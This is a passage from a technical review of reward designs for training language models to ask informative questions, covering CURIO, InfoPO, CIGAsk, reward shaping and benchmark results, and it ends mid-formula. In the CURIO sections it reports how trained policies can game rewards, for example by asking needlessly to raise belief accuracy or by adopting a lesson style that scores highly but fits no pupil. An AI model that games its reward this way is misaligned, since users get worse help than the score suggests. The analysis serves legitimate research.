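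*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, by Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), bears more directly on that point. In their system, a language model lists features that might matter to the user and phrases the questions, while a conventional statistical model represents the belief about how much each feature matters and selects the most informative comparison. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the belief can be updated properly with Bayes' rule. In user studies, the system learned people's preferences better than either a language model or conventional experimental design alone. Choudhury and colleagues consider this approach a good choice for a well-defined problem, but doubt that it suits large, open-ended ones, where a suitable statistical model may be hard to specify.

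### Questions that people find easy

Robotics researchers encountered the problem of unanswerable questions earlier, because their robots learn from people's choices between movements. The robot shows a person two or more movements and uses their choice to update its estimate of how much they value features such as speed. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car whose only information is that its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To halve that range, the car would have to ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, and nobody can feel that difference.

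An established method called volume removal tends to choose such questions. It picks the question expected to remove the most probability from the belief before rescaling, which amounts to maximising 1 − Σ p(q)², where p(q) is the predicted probability of answer q. This score depends only on how evenly the probability is divided among the answers. In the film example, the question about being scared scores 0.42 and the one about weekends scores 0.50, so volume removal would choose the weekend question, which is nearly useless. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing a person the same robot movement twice achieves the highest possible score, even though the person can only choose at random and the robot learns nothing.

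Information gain gives that query a score of zero, the lowest possible. The formula's second term, the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's preferences, also measures how unsure the user would be about the answer. Maximising information gain therefore favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. Bıyık and colleagues tested their approach in simulations and two user studies with a robot arm. They report that it learned more efficiently than the alternatives, including methods that ignore how hard a question is, and that participants preferred it.

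They prove that, under their model of how people behave, a robot learns at least as much by watching a person's demonstrations before asking questions as by asking questions first, because the questions can then address whatever the demonstrations left unclear. An assistant has a similar reason to read everything the user has already written before it asks anything.

The second proof gives a rule for when to stop asking. If each question carries a penalty for burdens such as the user's time, the robot should stop as soon as no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 nats per question, the film assistant would ask about being scared but never about weekends. The 0.05 is hard to choose because there is no natural way to convert a user's time into nats.

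### Paying for the calculation in advance

In 20 Questions, BED-LLM compares 15 questions against 15 hypotheses, which takes 225 predictions per turn, in addition to writing and filtering the hypotheses. The animal games took 5.6 times as long as with plain prompting. Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that sparing the user effort justifies the extra computation, since running language models will probably become cheaper. However, users may disagree if they have to wait longer for each question.

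Hartmann and colleagues move the calculation into training. Their method, amortised sequential information gathering (ASIG), uses BED-LLM's estimate as a reward, so the trained model writes informative questions straight away and runs as fast as the original. They trained the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 20 Questions, with 1,000 targets from 20 categories. Under a separate reward, the models gained 5 points for naming the target and lost 1 for any other question. This was the only reward for the first half of training, because the untrained models rarely guessed.

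They tested the models on animals and plants, two categories absent from training. Success rates were as follows:

| Model and category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

ASIG was 25 to 36 times as fast as BED-LLM and beat it on animals but not on plants. Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but improved the larger one's only slightly. Hartmann and colleagues haven't yet separated the effects of their two rewards, so the improvement may come largely from the reward for naming the target. The smaller model's more frequent guesses of specific targets after training suggest this. ASIG also needs known answers as labels for that reward, while BED-LLM doesn't need labels.

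The skill transferred weakly to MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and its rate of confident wrong answers fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, and its rate of confident wrong answers rose from 20.7% to 22.2%.

BED-LLM did surprisingly poorly on animals in this comparison. Choudhury and colleagues had used it to raise Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on the same animals from 8% to 63%. Hartmann and colleagues started from nearly the same rate with the 7B Qwen model but reached only 19.2%. With the 14B model, BED-LLM did worse than plain prompting on animals, although it did better on plants. Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation and had a much larger model answer the questions. Either difference could have affected the results, as could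 the quality of each small model's predictions. A developer shouldn't assume that the gains in the original paper will carry over to another model.

A model can also be trained to ask good questions without calculating information gain. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete profile of a film viewer and remove one fact at a time, beginning with the most specific. For each fact, a large model writes the question that would have revealed it. A smaller model, Gemma 7B, then learns to produce the right question from each incomplete profile. After training, it tended to ask about genres first and about details such as special effects later. The profiles it reconstructed from a simulated user's answers were also closer to the originals, and their ROUGE score, which measures overlapping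 wording, rose from 0.40 to 0.68. This score rises with any fact recovered, even one that would not change a recommendation.

### Looking further ahead

BED-LLM and the robot both use a greedy strategy, which means they choose the question with the highest immediate expected gain. This can fail when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose an assistant wants to know whether two housemates would enjoy the same film, and each is equally likely to want a comedy or a thriller, whatever the other wants. Asking one of them leaves the chance of agreement at 50%, so either question alone has an expected gain of zero, but asking both reveals whether they agree. A greedy assistant would instead choose any other question with a slight expected gain.

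The failure disappears if the assistant keeps a belief about each housemate's taste as well as about whether they agree. Each question then provides 0.693 nats of information, and the assistant asks both. Relatedly, Choudhury and colleagues note that if the belief leaves out something relevant that the user has said, the model must be given the earlier conversation when it predicts the next answer. BED-LLM normally omits the conversation at this step because including it lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons.

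Planning avoids the problem in principle, but the computation grows quickly. With 15 candidates per turn and two possible answers to each, looking two questions ahead means scoring 450 follow-up questions, and looking three ahead means scoring 13,500. Bıyık and colleagues point out that finding the best adaptive sequence of queries is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Greedy volume removal has a proven limit on how far it falls short of the best sequence, measured by the volume removed, but greedy information gain has no such guarantee. Choudhury and colleagues didn't compare any methods that search several questions ahead, so their results don't show how much planning would improve on the greedy strategy.

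Training could make planning practical, because a policy rewarded for its final belief can learn to open with questions that help only later. Hartmann and colleagues do this only in part, since their information reward covers a single question and their reward for naming the target covers that question and the next two.

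## How does training with a reward for learning about the user work, and does it help?

Training on information gain predates today's chatbots. *What Does the User Want?* (Geishauser, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used it to train a dialogue system that helps people find a restaurant or a laptop. The system picks from a fixed list of actions, such as asking for a price range, confirming it, giving an address or saying goodbye, rather than composing free text. A component called a belief tracker serves as the user model and keeps a separate probability distribution for each detail the user might specify, such as the price range or the type of food.

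### Rewarding only the questions

The system divides its decisions between two policies. The information policy can ask for a detail, confirm it or offer the user a choice of values. The general policy decides at each turn whether to hand over to the information policy, and takes all other actions itself. The task reward is −1 per turn, to discourage long conversations, plus 20 at the end if the dialogue succeeds.

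This reward is a poor guide for the information policy, because only the general policy can give users what they want. Geishauser and colleagues give an example. A user wants a restaurant, the system asks about the price range, and the user says something cheap. The tracker now assigns 50% to "cheap", 30% to "moderate" and 20% to "expensive". The system asks the user to confirm, the user says yes and requests the address, and "cheap" rises to 95%. The general policy then says goodbye without giving the address, so the dialogue fails and the system's two questions each receive a reward of −1, even though both were sensible.

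In an earlier version of the system, the information policy could "pass" while the other policy acted, and training credited the pass with whatever happened next, including a success. Without this workaround, an information policy trained on the task reward alone didn't learn at all.

Geishauser and colleagues replaced the information policy's task reward with one for the change in the belief about the detail it had asked about. They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each belief with the average of the two:

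JS(b,b′) = ½D(b‖m) + ½D(b′‖m), where m = ½(b + b′)

This number, measured in bits, is always between 0 and 1. It is 1.0 for the question about the price range and 0.22 for the confirmation, so both questions now receive some reward even though the dialogue failed.

The more familiar measures, entropy reduction and Kullback–Leibler divergence, would work badly here. Before the first question, the tracker assigns all its probability to "none" (the user hasn't mentioned a price range). After the reply, it spreads that probability over three prices. This raises the entropy from 0 to 1.03 nats, so a reward for reducing entropy would penalize a useful question. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one is infinite, because "cheap" had a probability of zero before the reply.

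In training, a simpler rule worked better than using the raw divergence as the reward. The information policy receives +1 if the divergence is at least 0.2 and −1 otherwise. Both questions in the example meet this threshold, though the second barely does. Asking the user to confirm again when "cheap" is already at 95% could hardly change the belief, so it would receive −1.

The reward applies only to actions that seek information, because users also volunteer information unprompted. If a user mentioned a budget just after the system had given an address, rewarding every action would teach the system to give addresses.

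This reward is ungrounded because it depends on how far the tracker's belief moves, not on what the user wants. The design leaves little room to exploit it. The information policy has only a few possible actions, and the general policy, which decides whether to ask at all, still receives a reward of −1 for every turn. The information reward therefore affects which question the system asks, and the task reward governs how many it asks. Training still needs the simulated user's goal to determine whether the dialogue succeeded.

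Geishauser and colleagues distinguish their reward from the curiosity rewards common in reinforcement learning, which encourage an agent to explore an unfamiliar environment and fade as the environment becomes familiar. A reward for learning about the user doesn't fade, because even a fully trained system has to learn about each new user.

### Faster learning, and a trial with people

The researchers tested the system in 18 simulated settings, which combined three subject areas with six sets of conditions. The conditions varied in how often the system misunderstood the user, how cooperative the user was, and whether a filter blocked unreasonable actions. The table shows average success rates after 400 and 4,000 training dialogues. STRAC was the strongest earlier method, and one version of it trained on all three subject areas, with three times as much data.

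| Method | Cambridge restaurants | San Francisco restaurants | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| With information gain | 92.5% → 97.7% | 87.9% → 93.8% | 87.3% → 91.7% |
| STRAC, same data | 86.4% → 96.4% | 81.7% → 91.3% | 81.0% → 89.8% |
| STRAC, three times the data | 91.5% → 95.9% | 88.3% → 92.1% | 88.0% → 91.6% |
| Hand-written rules | 96.3% | 90.4% | 88.5% |

The new system's main advantage over STRAC was faster learning. With the same data, it led by about six percentage points after 400 dialogues but by only one to three after 4,000. It overtook the hand-written rules only with the longer training.

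STRAC differs from this system in more than its reward, so it is more informative to compare the two-policy system with and without the information reward. When the system misunderstood the user 15% of the time, training with the reward settled after as few as 500 dialogues, and the outcome depended much less on the random starting point. The version without the reward narrowed the gap a little by 4,000 dialogues but never overtook the version with it at any rate of misunderstanding.

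Volunteers then held 400 dialogues with each version. They judged 71% of the dialogues successful with the information reward and 43% without it. With the reward, dialogues averaged 6.5 turns instead of 8.1, and users gave higher ratings for asking when necessary (3.8 against 3.0) and for overall performance (3.7 against 2.7). The two versions had been much closer with simulated users, averaging task rewards of 12.9 and 11.7.

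This result comes from a trial with real people, which is rare in this field. But both policies had trained on only 200 dialogues, because the researchers wanted to test how quickly the system learned, so the trial doesn't show how large the gap would be between fully trained versions. It also compared only one trained policy of each kind.

### One policy, two rewards

Wan and colleagues applied the idea to language models with CURIO, short for "Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective". In CURIO, a single policy writes everything the assistant says and receives both the task reward and the reward for learning about the user.

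Training involves four language models: the policy, a simulated user, a reward model and a user model. Only the policy learns. A training conversation goes as follows:

1. The policy reads the transcript and writes an utterance.
2. The simulated user replies.
3. The user model reads the longer transcript and outputs a new belief.
4. A formula turns this belief into the intrinsic reward for the turn. Depending on the variant, it also uses the previous belief, the true type or both.
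5. After the last turn, the reward model scores the whole conversation.
6. Reinforcement learning makes utterances more probable if they led to more reward than usual.

The policy maximises the expected value of

extrinsic reward + λ × (discounted sum of the intrinsic rewards)

The developer chooses the weight λ, which is 9.0 in the education task. Differential accuracy rewards a rise in the probability assigned to the true type. If a story-lover's answer raises the probability of "stories" from 0.5 to 0.9, this reward adds 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 to the teacher's total. How large this is depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

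One of two reasons Wan and colleagues give for adding a reward at each turn is that the task reward comes too late to show which turn led to it. A policy can still learn from this delayed reward by averaging over many conversations, but slowly.

The other is that some types of user are more common than others, so a policy can do fairly well by serving the majority and then stop improving. If seven in ten pupils prefer hands-on work, a teacher who always brings playdough suits 70% of them. The figure stays at 70% if the teacher starts asking about learning styles but hasn't learned to act on the answers, or would act on answers but never asks. Doing both raises it to 90%, assuming nine in ten pupils answer accurately. The task reward therefore doesn't encourage either change alone, but differential accuracy immediately gives an average reward of 0.25 for asking. Once the policy asks regularly,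 it has the answers in its transcript and can learn how to use them.

CURIO rewards every utterance, even those that ask nothing, without the restriction that Geishauser and colleagues considered necessary. If a pupil mentions unprompted that they love stories, the teacher is rewarded for whatever it said just before. This adds noise, but over many conversations an utterance that doesn't affect what pupils reveal should receive no more reward than average.

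### What the shaping theorem guarantees

Adding a reward can change which policy is best. For example, a teacher paid mainly for learning about pupils might interview them for an hour and never start the lesson. Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and one form of it is guaranteed not to change which policy is best.

The guarantee depends on a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, here to every point in the conversation. Each time the conversation moves from state s to state s′, potential-based shaping adds

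γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that no other form offers the same guarantee for every possible environment.

Three of CURIO's rewards have this form. Differential accuracy uses the accuracy as Φ, differential log accuracy uses the logarithm of the accuracy, and differential entropy uses the negative entropy. The rewards based on the level of accuracy or entropy don't have this form, and neither does the one based on divergence.

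The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over three turns, with later rewards discounted, the additions are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂)

The γΦ₁ from the first turn cancels the −γΦ₁ from the second, and γ²Φ₂ cancels in the same way. What remains is γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀. After T turns, the sum is

γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

The initial potential Φ₀ doesn't depend on what the policy does. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ_T shrinks towards zero in a conversation that never ends. Every policy's total reward then changes by the same amount, −Φ₀, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

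Lessons end, however, and the final potential then remains in the total. This potential depends on what the teacher has learned, and therefore on the policy. The table compares two teachers over three turns with γ = 1, each teaching the same pupil, who prefers stories. One teacher asks about learning styles at the first turn, and its belief that the pupil prefers stories rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the other learns nothing.

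| Teacher and treatment of the last turn | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks; final accuracy counts | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Never asks; final accuracy counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks; final potential set to zero | +0.4 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Never asks; final potential set to zero | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the final accuracy counts, the teacher who asks comes out 0.4 ahead, even without counting the reward for the lesson. If the final potential is zero, the two totals are equal, because the teacher who asks receives a bonus for asking and loses the same amount at the end. In that case, the bonus can help the policy discover good questions, but it can't make a question worthwhile if the task reward doesn't.

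In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) finds that the potential of the final state must be zero in tasks that end. Another fixed value would also work if every conversation had the same length or γ were exactly 1. Otherwise, the value is multiplied by γᵀ, which depends on the conversation's length, so the policy gains by stopping earlier or later.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) extended shaping to partially observable problems, with a potential that depends on the belief. It used this for planners that look only a few steps ahead, where the leftover potential is useful because it stands in for rewards beyond the planner's horizon. A finished lesson has no later rewards, so the same term rewards the belief itself.

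Wan and colleagues apply the theorem to their differential rewards. They hypothesise that these rewards make a good policy easier to learn without changing which policy is best. But the formula for differential accuracy makes no exception for the last turn. If training applies it there too, then with γ = 1 the policy is maximising

extrinsic reward + λ × (final accuracy − initial accuracy)

and the guarantee doesn't hold. The best policy for this objective can differ from the best one for the task.

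In the earlier lesson example, a second question about learning styles doesn't help the teacher choose the lesson, but it still raises expected accuracy by 0.07. With a weight of 9.0, the teacher gets a reward of 0.63 for asking, so it will ask whenever the reward model's penalty for a slightly worse lesson is less than 0.63.

When γ is below 1, the choice of potential also affects whether the reward favours longer or shorter conversations. Log accuracy and negative entropy are never above zero, so their leftover term is a penalty that shrinks as the conversation gets longer. If two policies finish with the same belief, the slower one can therefore earn a higher total. Accuracy is never negative, so its leftover term is a bonus that shrinks with length, which favours the faster policy.

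Differential rewards may still be a reasonable choice, because they can add only a limited amount to a conversation's total reward. With two equally likely types, a weight of 9.0 and γ = 1, differential accuracy can add at most 4.5 over a whole conversation, while a reward for the level of accuracy can add up to 9 at every turn. A developer who wants the theorem's guarantee still has to set the final potential to zero, though it isn't obvious that every developer should want that guarantee.

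### When the task reward ignores the user

Keeping the best policy the same is desirable only if the task reward already favours the right behaviour. In the fitness task it does, because the policy is rewarded only for recommending the plan that suits the user, which it can't do reliably without learning something about them.

In the education task, the reward model scores lessons without being told the pupil's learning style. The policy that Wan and colleagues trained on this reward alone adopted a style they call "role-playing video", which matches neither type of pupil but scores highly. A correctly shaped reward would not change which policy is best for this task. If one blended lesson scores best for everybody, it would still score best, and any personalisation that appeared during training would be a stage in learning to give that lesson.

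Lasting personalisation in this task must therefore arise either because training stops before it reaches the best policy or because the final-accuracy term changes which policy is best. In the second case, the differential rewards work partly because the theorem doesn't apply. The intrinsic reward then not only speeds up learning but also makes the objective take account of the user, which the original objective did not.

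The bonus still rewards suitable lessons only indirectly, because final accuracy measures how well the user model can identify the pupil from the transcript. A teacher could ask a clear question, learn that the pupil prefers stories and use playdough anyway. It would keep the full bonus as long as the playdough didn't make the user model less accurate. The bonus does encourage suitable lessons somewhat, because the transcript includes the lesson as well as the answers, and a pupil's delight in a story is further evidence that they prefer stories. But this effect depends on how the user model interprets transcripts.

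A more direct remedy would be to give the reward model the pupil's type. This would need no new labels about the pupils, because the accuracy-based rewards already use the type during training, but developers would need a reward model that can score how well a lesson suits a given type. The teacher would then earn task reward for adapting to the pupil, and the intrinsic reward could go back to being a learning aid, with its final potential set to zero.

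### Results in the fitness task

In the fitness task, the policy interviews a simulated user and then recommends one of eight exercise plans, so a random choice would succeed 12.5% of the time. The task tests whether the reward helps when the objective is already right.

The starting point was a policy that had learned by supervised fine-tuning, that is, by imitating example conversations. Wan and colleagues report these success rates:

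| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the task reward | 68.5% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with CURIO | up to 87.5% |

The intrinsic reward cut the failure rate from 31.5% to 12.5%, a reduction of 60%. Reinforcement learning with the task reward alone had cut it from 46% to 31.5%, or by about a third. The 12.5% failure rate, equivalent to 87.5% success, is the best result among several versions of the reward, and choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the benefit a little. Still, an improvement of 19 percentage points is too large to attribute to luck unless there were very few test conversations.

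The baseline and CURIO both use the user's correct plan as the label. The task reward checks the final recommendation against that plan once, and CURIO's accuracy-based intrinsic reward also checks the user model's belief against it at every turn. CURIO therefore needs no additional information about each user.

The user model does contribute its own knowledge, though. It has to connect a remark about a bad knee with a suitable plan before the policy can, and the policy may improve partly by learning that connection from it. A weaker user model would presumably help less. The result will probably carry over only to problems where an existing model can recognise the right type once the relevant facts are in the transcript.

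The task is also unusually favourable because the user type is the answer, so raising the belief in the correct plan is almost the same as recommending it. Most chatbot requests still require a lot of work after the assistant understands what the user wants.

Wan and colleagues also found that the baseline did noticeably worse with new users than with those in its training, while the policies trained with CURIO generalised better. They suggest that the baseline had memorised links between superficial details and plans. Such links are easy to find among 15 irrelevant attributes. If each attribute independently had a 5% chance of looking related to the correct plan by coincidence, the chance that at least one would look related is more than half.

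The suggestion is plausible because the two rewards respond differently to coincidences in the training data. Suppose most of the dog owners among the training users happen to need swimming. The task reward would then reinforce asking about pets and recommending swimming to dog owners. The user model stays fixed during training, so it doesn't learn this coincidence. Finding out that a user has a dog shouldn't make the model more confident that they need swimming, so asking about pets earns no intrinsic reward.

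This remains a hypothesis about what the policies learned. Two tests would be more direct than the success rate. One is to count how many of the policies' questions concern the five relevant attributes. The other is to change a user's irrelevant attributes while keeping the relevant five the same. A policy that had learned to ask the right questions should give the same recommendation.

### Results in the lessons

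The education task is harder to score because no rule determines whether a lesson is good. It uses a dataset of simulated conversations between teachers and pupils that Shani and colleagues published in 2024. Wan and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to compare pairs of conversations produced by two different policies. Gemini judged which teacher had adapted better to the pupil's true learning style and, separately, which conversation was better overall. A score of 50% means no difference between the policies. Gemini's judgments may not match people's.

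The judge compared the policy trained with differential accuracy to a baseline trained on the task reward alone. The policy with differential accuracy won 75.25% of the comparisons for personalisation to the pupil, but only 40.25% of those for conversation quality.

Differential log accuracy avoided this loss. Like all the accuracy-based rewards, it improved personalisation significantly, and it won 57.5% of the quality comparisons with the baseline, more than any other intrinsic reward. In the abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings, Wan and colleagues describe their method overall as improving personalisation "while maintaining conversation quality". That description fits differential log accuracy but not differential accuracy.

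In general, the potential-based rewards reduced quality less than the others did. The theorem can't fully explain this if the final potential counts, but the size of the rewards might. Over a ten-turn lesson with a weight of 9.0, a reward for the level of accuracy could total 90, compared with 4.5 for the differential version. A larger total reward for learning about the pupil makes the reward model's score for the lesson matter less.

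It is less clear why log accuracy did better than accuracy. Log accuracy penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and a teacher that avoids them may also hold a more coherent conversation. But the same weight produces rewards of different sizes under the two formulas. When the belief in the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a weight of 9.0 gives a reward of +3.6 for accuracy and +5.3 for log accuracy. Some of the difference in quality could come from the size of the reward rather than the formula, and separating the two would require comparing each formula at several weights.

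A developer would need to tune the weight for each new task. If it is too small, the policy has little reason to ask questions, and if it is too large, the policy teaches less well in order to become more certain about the user. Seeing this trade-off requires measuring both task success and accuracy about the user. In the education task, someone looking only at the 75.25% would have chosen a teacher whose conversations the judge rated lower than the baseline's.

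## What can the reward measure when the user's type is not known?

CURIO's accuracy-based rewards require the true type of every simulated user, which many datasets don't include. A dataset may instead supply a correct answer, a list of facts the user left out, or only a test of whether the task succeeded. Researchers have built turn-by-turn rewards from each. Most of these rewards still depend on a label, and the choice of label affects what the assistant learns to ask.

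### Changes in the assistant's next action

An assistant that has learned something useful from a reply will usually act on it. InfoPO, the method of Kong and colleagues, therefore rewards an utterance according to how much the user's reply changes the probability of what the assistant does next. Once a conversation is over, the policy scores its own next action twice, first with the user's reply in the transcript and then with the placeholder "No information found" instead:

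r = (1/L) Σ [ln π(y_k | h, o, y_<k) − ln π(y_k | h, ∅, y_<k)]

Here h is the conversation up to the reply, o is the reply, ∅ is the placeholder, and y₁ to y_L are the tokens (words or parts of words) of the next action. The policy scores text it has already written. This requires no new conversations, but the extra scoring made training take about 1.63 times as long.

In the lesson example, suppose the teacher chooses a lesson with a single token, and its probability of telling a story is 0.5 without the pupil's reply and 0.9 after the pupil mentions stories. If the teacher then tells a story, the reward for its question is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588. If it brings out the playdough, the reward is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.609. The average reward, weighted by the probabilities after the reply, is 0.368, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities with and without the reply.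 InfoPO applies the divergence to the assistant's actions, whereas CURIO applies it to beliefs about the user.

An answer that leaves the next action unchanged, such as the name of the pupil's dog, earns nothing. The reward is similar to the value of information, which is also zero for facts that don't affect a decision. But InfoPO rewards any change in the action, while the value of information counts only improvements. InfoPO can also under-reward a useful question. For example, a customer's budget may later determine the recommendation, but asking about it earns almost nothing if the assistant would have asked the same next question without knowing the budget.

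Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the next action, given the conversation so far. The theorem compares the policy's behaviour after a reply with its average behaviour over all the replies the user might have given. Training replaces that average with the policy's behaviour after a placeholder reply, "No information found". Leaving aside the division by L, this adds the divergence between the average behaviour and the behaviour after the placeholder to the expected reward. The divergence can be positive even if the mutual information is zero. For example, a teacher might tell the same story after every possible answer but repeat its question after the placeholder. Its questions would then earn a reward even though the pupil's answers made no difference. Kong and colleagues report that their results hold up with other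 placeholders.

A second theorem gives the least information that success requires. If the user has one of M equally likely goals and the assistant identifies it with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the expected total reward must be at least

ln M − h(δ) − δ ln(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability δ. For eight equally likely exercise plans and a success rate of 87.5%, the minimum is 1.46 nats. The theorem doesn't run in the other direction. A policy could react strongly to every reply and still recommend the wrong plan.

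The practical reason to use the reward is a weakness in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training algorithm that many recent methods use. GRPO samples several conversations that start from the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them fail, they all score the average and the policy learns nothing, even if one contained a good question. At the start of Kong and colleagues' training, 31% to 42% of groups had identical outcomes in two of their test suites, and 76% to 81% in the third. InfoPO gives its information reward the most weight when a group's outcomes are identical and less as they diverge.

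The three suites are UserGym, which has eight tasks such as travel planning and inferring a user's intention; ColBench, in which the assistant writes a program after discussing what the program should do; and τ²-Bench, which covers customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. GPT-4o-mini played the user. The table gives averages over 13 scores, most of which are success rates, although one task's score can exceed 1.

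| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Strongest other reinforcement learning method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO without the adjustable weight | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO without the task reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |

In the bottom row, which comes closest to training without labels, the larger model improved only slightly and the smaller one ended a little below its untrained level. Most of the training signal comes from the task reward, which can be calculated only if somebody knows the user's goal or writes the program's tests. The adjustable weight also matters, since without it the larger model did slightly worse than the strongest competing method. Gains were also small on the hardest suite, τ²-Bench, where the 7B model succeeded in 16% to 19% of tasks, about one percentage point more than that method.

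There is some evidence that the reward identifies useful turns. Kong and colleagues sorted the assistant's actions on τ²-Bench into good and meaningless ones. Feedback after a good action changed the next step far more than feedback after a meaningless one (0.380 against 0.017). During training on UserGym, the reward also became concentrated in the first few turns as the policies learned to ask before acting.

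### Support for a known answer

Li and colleagues also compare a transcript that includes the user's reply with one that leaves it out. In their method, CIGAsk, the comparison concerns the correct answer y*, which the dataset supplies:

IG = ln P_ref(y* | h, u) − ln P_ref(y* | h, no reply)

Here h is the conversation up to and including the assistant's question, and u is the user's reply. P_ref is the probability given by a copy of the model that stays frozen during training. Both terms include the question, so the policy gets no credit for a hint in its own wording, such as "Do you mean 2019?" The reward is limited to the range from −0.5 to 2.0 nats and multiplied by 0.3.

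Given the request about an operating loss carryforward, a prompted model asked for more context. The simulated user only repeated the subject of the request, and the model gave the wrong figure, 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and gave the correct figure, 73,260. The reward favours the trained model's question because a reply that names the year raises the probability of 73,260 much more than one that repeats the request.

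A policy can't learn to start asking questions through this reward, because a conversation without questions earns no information reward. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus that depends on whether the dataset marks the request as ambiguous. The policy gains 0.30 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.30 for not asking. It also loses 0.30 for asking about a clear request, and gets no bonus for answering one directly.

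The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-4o as the user. In the table, F1 measures how closely the answer's words match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | F1 | F1 where the model asked | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
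| No information reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Scored by the current policy, not a frozen copy | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The bonus mainly determines how often the model asks, and the information reward improves what it asks. The bonus also affects question quality, though. Without it, about twice as many of the questions failed, because the model answered its own question or restated the request. The information reward mattered more for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Without this reward, that model asked about as often, but the F1 of its answers after asking fell almost to zero.

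Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so a model that asks about 26.0% of clear requests would ask many unnecessary questions. At the measured rates, about six in ten of its questions would concern requests that were already clear. This share depends heavily on the starting model. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, it asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, which would reduce the share of unnecessary questions to about one in six. Gemma's F1 was 0.774, slightly lower than Qwen's.

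### Should the scorer stay fixed?

Li and colleagues freeze the scoring model so that the reward for a given exchange stays the same throughout training. They contrast this with InfoPO and IGPO, two methods in which the policy being trained also calculates the reward. As they describe it, IGPO, a method for search agents, rewards a turn for raising that policy's probability of the correct answer.

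The reward for the same question could drift during training. In this invented example, a reply that names the year might raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 early in training, a gain of 1.39 nats. Later, the policy may have been trained on the table so often that it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 before the reply and 0.9 after it, a gain of 0.41 nats. The reward has fallen by about 70%, although the question would be just as useful with a new table.

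The last row of the table supports freezing the scorer. With the current policy as the scorer, F1 was 0.607, lower than the 0.744 without any information reward, so the drifting score seems to have hurt performance. But Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was luck. They also changed the scorer only in their own method and didn't run IGPO or InfoPO. InfoPO improved on its competitors while scoring with the current policy, so a moving scorer doesn't always ruin training.

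Freezing the scorer does not protect against bad replies, because a good question followed by a false reply can still get a low or negative reward. Li and colleagues repeated the training with smaller models playing the user. A 7B simulator gave nearly the same result as GPT-4o (F1 of 0.783), but a 3B simulator reduced F1 to 0.677. In a manual check of eight ambiguous cases, the 7B simulator's answers matched the user's true intention in all eight, and the 3B simulator's in only one.

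Li and colleagues also point out that STaR-GATE, which trains a policy to imitate whole conversations, does not credit each turn separately. The policy therefore learns to ask any wasted questions in a chosen conversation along with the useful ones.

### Counting the facts that a question recovers

A correct answer is harder to specify for a request such as "recommend a laptop" than for a question about a financial table. Another option is to list what the user left out and count how much of it the assistant recovers. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, create such lists from complete requests that real users sent to a commercial assistant. They use language models to mark each request's goals and details and then remove some of them. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Help me work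 on this article". The missing goal, format and focus are known from the original request.

These labels don't require users to rate anything, and the hidden information reflects what a person actually wanted, which an invented profile might not. Language models do the annotation, and they agreed strongly with human annotators in a check. The resulting dataset, VagueBench, has 4,930 complete requests with an average of 1.4 goals and 4.6 details each.

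The training method, DialogGRPO, gives each question the reward

R = Q + α min(n, n_max)

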